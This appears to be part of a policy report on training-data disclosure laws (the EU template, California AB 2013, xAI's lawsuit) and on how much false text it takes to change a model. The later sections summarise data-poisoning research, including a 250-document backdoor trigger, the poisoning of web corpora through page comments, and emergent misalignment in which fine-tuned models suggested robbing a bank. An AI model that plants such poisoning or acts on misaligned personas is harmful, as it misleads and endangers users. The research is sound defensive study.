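The Initiative's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre et al., 2025), covers nearly 4,000 public datasets from 1990 to 2024, in 608 languages and from 67 countries. The number of languages and countries has grown, but relative coverage has not significantly improved since 2013. New datasets have appeared in neglected languages, but many more have appeared in the languages that already dominated.

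Documentation of finished models is even patchier. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of all 1,922,385 models then on Hugging Face. Only 7.1 per cent named a training dataset, and about 30 per cent named the model they were built on. These figures include many abandoned experiments, since fewer than 8 per cent of the models had even one "like", so the models that people use may have better records. Among 3,338 datasets that the audit examined more closely, 96.5 per cent had no licence file, though some of these will have had a licence in their online listing instead. In the same group, 35 per cent had no README, the file that normally describes a dataset's contents.

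### The EU's summary template

Because voluntary documentation is so uneven, supporters of disclosure want the law to require it of providers. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. This includes providers of free, open models. They must all fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

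| Part | What the provider must give |
|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.2: identity | Provider, model version, date of release in the EU, and any model it modified, with a link to that model's summary |
| 1.3: general characteristics | Types of media, size in one of three ranges, kinds of content, date of the newest data, languages, and regional or demographic features if that information is readily available |
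| 2.1: public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset, and a general description of the rest |
| 2.2: private datasets | For content licensed from rightsholders, only that such licences exist and the type of media; for other private datasets, the names if already public, otherwise a general description |
| 2.3: material collected from the web | Name, purpose and behaviour of each crawler, dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
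| 2.4: user data | Whether the provider trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products |
| 2.5: synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, or a description if they are not on the market |
| 2.6: other sources | A description, for example of digitised books or of labels by hired workers |
| 3.1: copyright | Steps to respect rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining |
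| 3.2: illegal content | Steps to keep illegal material out of the training data |

Small and medium-sized companies can list fewer web domains, only the top 5 per cent or 1,000, whichever is lower. Section 3.3, which covers any other information about how the provider processed the data, is optional.

The Commission expects the summary to help copyright holders enforce their rights, researchers study a model's limitations, and companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is. The form serves copyright holders best, because they can look for their own websites in the domain list. The Commission also recommends that providers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they collected text from a domain that is not on the list, but this is voluntary.

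The form is less useful for judging imbalance, because providers don't have to reveal the proportions of their sources. For text, the three size ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so the middle range spans a factor of 10,000. A hospital might learn that a model was trained on both journal articles and patient forums, but not whether the ratio was 15 to 1 or 1 to 15. The Commission left out the exact mix to protect trade secrets.

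Providers can also disclose little about small sources. A public dataset is "large" if it exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data of its type. In HC4, the medical corpus of 89 billion tokens, that would be about 2.7 billion tokens. Its clinical guidelines, which a doctor may care about more than any other part, come to only 0.03 billion, so if they were a separate dataset, a provider could cover them with a general description.

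The form barely covers false text. Section 3.2 concerns illegal content, and a provider need not report whether it removed retracted articles or repealed laws. The mandatory parts also leave out documents that a model retrieves to answer a question, unless the model learns from them.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office will check that a provider has filled in the form properly, but not whether particular works were in the training data. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed several other duties, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the obligations on general-purpose models still stand.

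### California's twelve topics

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. According to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013 New California AI Law Mandates Disclosure GenAI Training Data*, its aims include helping people to compare competing systems and to compensate for a system's shortcomings. Under the text in the State of California's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, covering these topics:

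1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose.
3. The number of data points, as a range or an estimate if necessary.
4. The types of data points, meaning the types of labels or, for unlabelled data, its general characteristics.
5. Whether the datasets contain anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them.
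7. Whether they contain personal information.
8. Whether they contain aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers rather than individuals.
9. Whether the developer cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose.
10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues.
11. When the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data.

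Half of these topics begin with "whether", so a developer could arguably answer most of them in a word or two. The topics on cleaning and collection dates are the most relevant to false and outdated text. A developer who had checked a medical corpus against Retraction Watch could report the check under topic 9, for which the EU form has only an optional box. But the law does not require developers to disclose the proportions of the sources, the groups or places the text covers, or how many errors they found.

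California's AB 2013 exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and national security systems available only to federal bodies. The law sets no penalty of its own, but Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) discusses possible enforcement through the state's Unfair Competition Law. The AI company xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court.

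### Companies that only fine-tune

Most developers of specialised models start from someone else's general model, and the two laws treat these developers differently. In the EU, a company that modifies a model has to publish a summary only if the change is large enough for the company to count as the provider of a new model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original. A company above the threshold describes only the text it added and names the model it modified.

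Very few specialised models would reach that threshold. Training a given model takes roughly the same computation for each token, so one can compare amounts of text instead. Meta trained LLaMA 2 on 2 trillion tokens, a third of which is 667 billion. Me-LLaMA, a medical model built on it, added 129 billion, or about 6 per cent of the original. A company starting from the smaller DeepSeek V4 model, which was trained on 32 trillion tokens, could add more than 10 trillion before the duty applied. That is over 100 times the size of a typical large financial corpus, which has 100 billion tokens.

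The provider of the original model must still publish a summary, but that summary won't mention the medical or legal text used in later training. The EU rule can therefore leave undisclosed the training text that matters most to a doctor or lawyer.

California has no such threshold. Its definition of training includes fine-tuning, and it counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a system as a developer. Substantial modification includes retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes how the system works or performs. The developer has to describe only the data it used itself. If the company with the 12,000 heart-failure questions offered its model to the public in California, it would probably have to describe those questions but not the text used to train the original model.

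However, the law covers only systems for use by "members of the public", a phrase that excludes "a hospital's medical staff member". On a plain reading, a company could supply the heart-failure model to hospital doctors without publishing anything. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers nurses, because American hospitals often use "medical staff" to mean doctors and a few other senior practitioners.

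### Rules for particular fields

A US federal rule partly fills this gap but is about to end. Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supply with it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes include who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks, its performance, and the plans for monitoring it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines such tools as those that support decisions using relationships derived from training data, a definition broad enough to include language models.

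The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, the federal agency that runs the certification programme, withdrew the requirement in October 2026, effective 28 December. The agency had planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule removes only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still removes the source attributes.

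The agency argued that clinicians rarely looked at the attributes while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that other federal rules already cover algorithm safety. A large majority of the public comments opposed the change. Some commenters replied that the attributes were mainly for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. This answers the point about clinicians well, since one careful reader on a purchasing committee can protect every patient in a hospital. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small clinic may have little power to insist.

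Medical researchers have a separate guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, which Jack Gallifant and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. It is a checklist of 19 main items for studies that develop or test language models in health care. Researchers should describe the sources, languages and countries of their data, give the dates of the oldest and newest text, and explain how they dealt with missing or imbalanced data. These details would help a hospital more than either law's summary. But the guideline is voluntary unless a journal requires it, and a company that never publishes a study has no reason to follow it.

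Article 10 of the EU's AI Act goes further by setting standards for the data itself. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include some that assess people's credit, prioritise emergency patients or help judges research the law. As passed in 2024, it requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also look for biases and gaps, and consider where people will use the system. A company would struggle to justify training a triage system for rural Portugal on notes from a single Boston hospital. But developers keep the evidence in technical files for the authorities, so Article 10 gives outside researchers little information about the data.

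These duties are not yet in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. In the original Act, those products included medical devices.

China also focuses on the quality of the data rather than on publication. Its voluntary standard for the security of pretraining and fine-tuning data, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers how developers collect, prepare and use training text. Under a related Chinese document from 2024, on basic security requirements for generative AI services, reviewers draw at least 4,000 training items at random, and at least 96 per cent must be free of 31 listed risks. For medical services, one of those risks is content that seriously contradicts accepted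 science. A corpus could pass with up to 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000, and a rare but dangerous error, such as a wrong dose in one item out of 100,000, would probably not appear in the sample.

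## The case against compulsory disclosure

Some companies say disclosure laws force them to reveal valuable secrets, while some researchers who want to hold those companies to account say the laws require the wrong information. Changing a law to satisfy one group could easily make the other's complaint worse.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In January the company asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop California from enforcing the law against it during the case.

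xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) begins with property. Under California law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. xAI says this covers the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. It gives the example of a legal model. Many developers would collect judgments from court websites, but one might also use less obvious sources or assemble its own set of briefs on common legal questions, and a rival that learned of these could go and get them too. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. xAI argues that publication takes the whole of a secret, because a secret has value only while its owner can keep others out.

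The argument that disclosure helps competitors is probably stronger for specialised models than for general ones. Every large developer collects web pages, so rivals learn little when one discloses it. But a small company's legal model may owe most of its advantage to one collection that no rival has thought of using.

Second, xAI argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by making it publish statements it would rather not make. The amendment protects a right not to speak, even when the statement is a plain fact. xAI also argues that the law's aim is partly political because, according to a legislative analysis, it will help "identify and mitigate biases". It cites a 2024 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which applied the strictest constitutional test to a law making social media companies report on their content-moderation policies.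 xAI adds that people choose a model by how well it performs, so test results would serve them better than a list of inputs.

Some evidence supports that last point. Jia and colleagues could not show that the number or share of documents supporting a false medical claim predicted whether models would repeat it. But a user can act on some facts without technical knowledge. A lawyer who reads that a developer stopped collecting statutes in 2023, which a test score would not show, knows to look up anything newer.

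Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he accepted in addressing the property argument that details of datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found xAI's description of its own datasets too general and abstract. xAI may be able to fix this, since a company can usually show a judge its secrets under seal.

The speech claim depended on which of three tests applied:

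- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a law that fits it tightly. Few laws pass.
- Under the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.
- Under the lighter test from *Zauderer* (1985), the state can require businesses to give purely factual, uncontroversial information, unless the duty is unjustified or unduly burdensome.

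Extracts from the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that the judge applied *Central Hudson*. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a product, and saw nothing political in a consumer wanting to know whether a developer used certain medical data. The judge did not apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has seldom used it outside misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but an injunction requires a likelihood. The judge added that later evidence might show that the summaries are of limited use.

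xAI had also called the law too vague, because it does not define "dataset" and gives no idea whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. The judge thought the list of twelve topics made the duty clear enough for now, and noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed, arguing in its opening brief that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity" and that the judge had speculated about what the state might prove later, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The argument is serious because *Central Hudson* requires the state to justify its law, while the rules on injunctions require the challenger to show that it will probably win. On a thin record, the result can depend on which burden comes first. California answered that the law advances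 "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) describes the rest of the state's reply. California regards the summaries as factual product information that helps people compare systems and work out where a system's biases or limitations might come from. Its lawyers also say that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. xAI says it had already posted a limited summary that revealed no trade secrets, so its fear is that California will demand more. In September the company replied that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals.

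In a brief supporting the state, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and civil society groups compare the summaries to the ingredient list on food and ask the court to apply *Zauderer*. The comparison holds for secrecy, because an ingredient list does not reveal the recipe. But American food labels list ingredients in order of weight, whereas AB 2013 requires only the number of data points, which can be a general range, and does not make developers rank their sources.

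The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief supporting California, from an organisation that exists to defend free speech. The brief argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, and that xAI has not shown an undue burden on its speech. In a statement on the brief, the Institute adds that AI companies should not be the ones to decide what the public learns about their systems.

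The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair, because the law's list of topics is expressly open-ended. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled as of 28 November. The court is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief. Judge Bernal has paused the main case in the meantime, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

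The Ninth Circuit might accept AB 2013's simple factual topics but object to the open-ended part, judging by its ruling on California's climate disclosure laws. On 9 November, it let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

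The legal test the court applies could matter more than whether xAI wins. According to the legal think tank LawAI, xAI wants to limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. That would cast doubt on other AI laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make large developers publish safety frameworks, and on common financial and environmental disclosure rules. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the case could upend such laws even if the company, now called SpaceXAI, loses. The court could uphold AB 2013 under a demanding test that other laws would fail. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably have a narrower effect, because it would depend on xAI's particular secrets or on the wording of one statute.

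### Listing every work

AB 2013 requires a summary, but some copyright owners want to know whether a developer used their book or drawing. AB 412, another California bill, would require developers to document the copyrighted works in their training data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposed it. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, Mullin (2025) writes for the EFF that the bill threatened small developers in the name of transparency. In July 2025 it became a two-year bill, so it could not advance before 2026. The EFF called the delay a victory for innovation and the open web.

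Developers would find it hard to identify every copyrighted work in their training data. Copyright in the United States arises automatically when someone writes or draws something, so no register lists every protected work. The smaller DeepSeek V4 model was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which would make 32 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. A program that correctly identified the contents of 99.99 per cent of them would still get 3.2 million wrong. A web page can also contain several works by different people, or an unsigned copy of an article from elsewhere. A large company could pay for the search and for the lawsuits over its mistakes, but a small one might give up.

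Supporters of such duties can reply that a summary gives the owner of a work very little information. Popular AI describes an illustrator who wonders whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. A summary under AB 2013 may give her the name of a source and the dates of collection, but the developer need not disclose whether the drawing was included. The developer holds the data, and searching it for one named work is much easier than listing everything in it. A law could therefore require developers to answer individual requests instead of publishing a complete list. Exact copies of text would be fairly easy to find, but altered images or short extracts would be much harder.

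One lawsuit gives both supporters and opponents of compulsory disclosure reason for caution. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in California doubted that Meta had identified all the magazines it used to train an AI tool. Meta had disclosed nine issues from a period of 17 years, and the judge called it "rather fanciful" that there were no others. An outsider reading the list could not tell whether the works were hard to identify, even for a very large company, or Meta had not looked hard enough.

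Training documents are easier to list in medicine and law than in illustration, because the most important ones have identifiers, such as digital object identifiers for journal articles and official numbers for statutes. A developer could look up the journal articles in a medical corpus much as Gracia looked up retracted papers, so a duty to list those articles would be far more realistic than a duty to list every copyrighted work. An itemised list of hospital notes, however, could expose patients.

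### What a list of contents leaves out

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that disclosure laws produce too little accountability, because knowing what is in a dataset gives little insight into why someone included it or how anyone could contest the choice. For example, a developer may disclose that it runs a crawler to collect web pages, but outsiders do not know how the crawler finds new pages or which it collects first. Research on crawlers shows that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions.

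The same thing happens with specialised text. A summary of the legal corpus described earlier could accurately list "8.3 million US court opinions", but a lawyer reading it would not learn that the team had thrown out the shortest rulings. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned their data and for what purpose, but a single sentence about "removing low-quality documents" might be enough to comply.

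Orr wants disclosure to cover the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset. The gaps Orr identifies include how crawlers choose pages and how developers acquire and label licensed and user data and judge its suitability. For a medical corpus, this might mean explaining why the team kept patient forums, what standard a document had to meet, and who decided when reviewers disagreed. Orr also warns that documentation written afterwards makes a messy process look neat and every decision look inevitable. In an earlier study of dataset creators, Orr (2024) concluded that datasets reflect their makers' personal judgements and trade-offs. A log that developers fill in as they work, like the one *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes, would therefore be better evidence than a summary that lawyers write just before release.

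*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites an argument by Guha and colleagues that disclosure rules can be cheap and feasible without giving consumers any protection they can act on.

One reply comes from Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1*, which argues for a minimum standard of disclosing which sources went into which datasets. The post concedes that this would not be enough for full accountability, but argues that other forms of regulation need it. Disclosing contents can also reveal faults that no statement of reasons would mention. If the people who built the EU law dataset that Gracia searched never thought about corrigenda, for example, they had no decision to explain. A developer can also give a respectable reason for almost any choice, whereas outsiders can check a list of contents against the data.

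An American law that required developers to publish the explanations Orr proposes would probably be easier to challenge than AB 2013, the law at issue in xAI's case. The trade secrets xAI claims include its methods of selecting and cleaning data. *Zauderer* covers only factual and uncontroversial statements, and a developer's explanation of why it judged a source unreliable or biased is partly opinion. Such an explanation looks more like the content-moderation reports to which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny in 2024.

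### Disclosure to a regulator or auditor

Most of these objections concern how a law is designed or making records public. A developer could instead give its records confidentially to a regulator or an independent auditor.

| Objection | What it counts against | Does it apply to confidential disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals learn trade secrets | Publishing sources, sizes and methods | Mostly not, although a leak would do harm |
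| The state compels speech | Any compulsory statement | Yes, but less strongly, because the company does not have to address the public |
| Consumers cannot use the information | Public summaries | No, if the auditor knows the field |
| The duty is vague | Laws with undefined terms | Yes, until the law defines them |
| Nobody can list every work | Item-by-item duties | Yes for a full list, but an auditor could search the data directly |
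| Small developers cannot afford it | Any duty, especially one without a size threshold | Yes |
| A list hides the decisions | Summaries of contents alone | Yes, unless the auditor can read internal records and question staff |

xAI itself complains that AB 2013 gives companies no way to mark information as confidential, and cites court orders that protect AI training data from disclosure during lawsuits. A confidential system would answer that complaint and could also give an auditor the reasons that Orr wants to see.

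Disclosure to a regulator alone would help outsiders less than public disclosure, because independent researchers could not search the text for faults the regulator had not thought to look for. A law could still require developers to publish the kinds of sources they used and the dates of collection, while an auditor saw the full list of sources, their proportions and the log of decisions. Hospitals and law firms could use the dates immediately but would have to rely on the auditor for the proportions.

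## How much false text it takes to change a model

How clean a corpus needs to be depends on how much false text it takes to change a model. If one false article in 100,000 is enough to change what a model tells patients, almost any filter will leave too much behind, while a quick check might do if it takes one in four. Researchers have published figures near both ends of that range, but some measured false text as a share of the whole corpus and others as a share of the statements about one fact. They also looked for different effects in the model's answers, from naming the wrong capital city to suggesting a bank robbery.

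### False medical articles in a general corpus

In the best-known experiment, Alber and colleagues replaced some of the text in the Pile with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. They chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, according to the technology news site TechSpot. In the first tests, false articles made up 0.5 or 1 per cent of the training text. The models produced more harmful content on the targeted topics and on medical topics that the false articles did not cover.

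Alber and colleagues then reduced the amount of false text. In their main result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent) with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8 per cent increase in harmful content. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles. If a normally trained model gave harmful answers to 20 prompts in 100, this increase would bring the number to about 21, or to about 25 if the figure means percentage points. The altered models did as well as the others on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by its published scores would not have noticed a difference. The models were small, with 1.3 and 4 billion parameters.

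An ordinary web corpus may already contain this much misinformation. Jia and colleagues estimated that 46,000 documents in Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, support a link between vaccines and autism. That is the same density as 2,000 articles in 100 billion tokens, though the exact match is a coincidence and some of the documents may make the claim only in passing. The Pile presumably contained misinformation already, so the experiment measured the effect of adding more.

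The dose was also larger than the figure of 0.001 per cent suggests, because most of the Pile has nothing to do with vaccines. The 60 topics together appeared in about 4.5 per cent of its documents, or an average of roughly 0.075 per cent each. If vaccines were about as common as the average topic, around one in 75 documents about them would have been false.

### When true and false statements compete

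Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, directly controlled the balance between true and false text. They took 52 well-known facts and gave each a plausible wrong answer, such as "tiger" for the fastest animal. They wrote both versions in many styles, including news reports and forum posts, and continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models on only these statements.

| Share of statements that were false | Cases in which the model preferred the false answer |
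|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50 to 100 per cent, but the detailed results support that figure only from 90 per cent upwards.

In another 25 to 35 per cent of cases, the model's answer matched neither version. If one takes 30 per cent as typical and sets those cases aside, the false answer won about 7 to 13 per cent of the rest when a tenth of the statements were false, 39 to 47 per cent at half, and 79 to 91 per cent at the top. The models therefore gave the false version about as often as it appeared in the text. Next-word training should have roughly this effect. If f statements complete a sentence falsely and t complete it truthfully, the best prediction gives the false ending a probability of

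p = f / (f + t)

The share of statements that were false mattered more than the amount of false text. Training ran for 12,000 steps of up to 1,024 tokens, or about 236,000 tokens per fact. When a tenth of the statements were false, training included about 24,000 tokens of false text per fact, and the models still mostly answered correctly. When every statement was false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 steps, or at most 20,000 tokens per fact.

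Churina and colleagues also found that the altered models did much worse on a test of common sense, while their scores for truthfulness and alignment mostly held steady. Benchmarks can therefore reveal some damage, but a developer could not tell from a poor common-sense score which facts had changed. The training was also unusually concentrated, whereas a medical corpus would surround any false statement with text on thousands of other subjects.

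### Why 250 documents can be enough

One widely repeated finding seems to contradict all this. Souly and colleagues (2025) altered the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and as few as 250 documents were enough at every size. As UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains, people had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

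Those 250 documents created a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave abnormally when a particular phrase appears in the prompt. Ordinary text does not contain the phrase, so the model learns what should follow it only from those documents. In the formula above, t is 0 and p is 1, however large the corpus.

A false claim competes with correct text on the same subject. If 250 documents give the wrong dose of a common drug and 2,250 give the right one, 10 per cent are false. In a corpus ten times larger, with 22,500 correct documents, the same 250 would make up only 1.1 per cent. The backdoor experiment therefore does not show that 250 articles could change what a model says about vaccines. A false claim about a new drug is closer to the backdoor case, because hardly anyone has written about the drug.

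### What reaches the corpus and what remains after instruction training

False text matters only if it gets through a developer's collection and cleaning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment on a web page would get through. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of sampled Common Crawl pages. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of test comments survived when the page was converted to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters used for Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall estimate of 0.13 per cent.

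The 0.13 per cent figure is the chance that a comment intended for a randomly chosen page would end up in the corpus, not the share of existing corpora that is false. For comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. Another developer's filters might let through more or less.

Graf and colleagues also trained models from scratch with small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company. The table shows the rise, in percentage points, over a model of the same size trained without the added text. The token counts are based on training with about 40 tokens per parameter.

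| Parameters | Share of training tokens | Added tokens | Rise before instruction training | Rise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before instruction training, similar numbers of added tokens had similar effects, even when their share of the training data was ten times larger in one case than in the other. One would expect this if a corpus contains little text comparing the two companies. The models also differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

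Instruction training, which contained none of the promotional text, removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of it at the highest dose, and the largest about 14 per cent. Developers should not rely on instruction training to remove medical falsehoods, because Graf and colleagues measured preferences between companies rather than beliefs about facts, and TechSpot reports that instruction tuning did not repair the models that Alber and colleagues had trained on misinformation.

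### Direct answers and later decisions

Most of these experiments measure a model's answers about the altered fact. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, also measured decisions that depend on that fact. They trained one copy of a model on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and a control copy on the true versions, with the same number of statements in the same positions. They used a second control copy to measure how much two models trained on true statements differ by chance.

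After training on false capitals, one model scored 4.39 points lower on MMLU, a general test, than it had before. The score of a control model trained on true capitals also fell, and the difference between the two was only 0.31 points, which could easily be due to chance. Almost all of the loss therefore came from the extra training itself rather than from the false text.

To test decisions, Tian and Rizoiu used a game with eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was in a given group of four cities, and a fixed rule turned its answers into a choice of card. The rule could correct one wrong answer.

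After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 per cent of direct tests. In the game, the false card came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the truthful controls. Overall accuracy fell further, by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because when some answers pointed to the true capital and others to the false one, the rule could select a third city. Gemma-2-9B had the largest drop, from 88.1 to 61.7 per cent.

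A model that passed a direct test could also still make bad decisions. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the model's choice changed from the true card to the false one. In these cases, the training had brought the two capitals' probabilities much closer together without changing which was higher.

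The second part of the study used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts had said that police in New South Wales arrested more than 180 people for arson, but 183 people had faced legal action and police had charged only 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 256,000 tokens of text that included 100 false passages, which made up about 4,500 tokens, or 1.76 per cent of the total. They trained other copies of the model on corrected passages or neutral text.

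The models were then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Those trained on the false passages asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after corrected training and 1 after neutral training. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson, and 13 of the 15 assertions were in answers to those ten. The size of the effect is uncertain because the three training runs on the false passages produced 5, 2 and 8 assertions out of 12.

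Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure of 183, so an auditor who searched for the number would have missed the other eight. A further experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but described "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58 per cent of answers. Passages that gave 183 but correctly described charges led to no such claims. For a medical corpus, this suggests that checking doses and percentages is not enough, because the number of patients in a passage can be right while the claim that a drug caused their illness is false.

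### Bad advice and misbehaviour in other fields

Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers in one domain can also change its behavior in others. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, and it began giving malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each field, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Models fine-tuned on the correct answers behaved normally. A model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused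 slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to find.

To explain this, Wang and colleagues compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found a pattern that is normally active when a model processes speech by morally dubious characters, and strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave. Fine-tuning on bad advice may strengthen this pattern because a stronger pattern makes the bad answers easier to predict, but the pattern is also linked to many other kinds of bad behaviour.

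They then mixed good and bad answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misbehaviour appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with insecure code it took 75 per cent. At 5 per cent, the models still scored zero for misbehaviour, although the internal pattern was already more active.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used the career, car and education sets from the same collection. An open model, OLMo 3 7B, gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time after training on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Training on a random 5 per cent of them, or 295 examples, had about the same effect, while 1 per cent was too little. The rate ranged from about 20 to 60 per cent depending on which 5 per cent the team used.

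In Wang and colleagues' study, 5 per cent produced no visible misbehaviour, but in Paulo and colleagues' study it produced the full effect. The number of bad examples was almost the same, 300 and 295, but Wang and colleagues mixed theirs with 5,700 good answers, whereas Paulo and colleagues used theirs alone. The good answers most likely explain the different results, although the models and subjects also differed.

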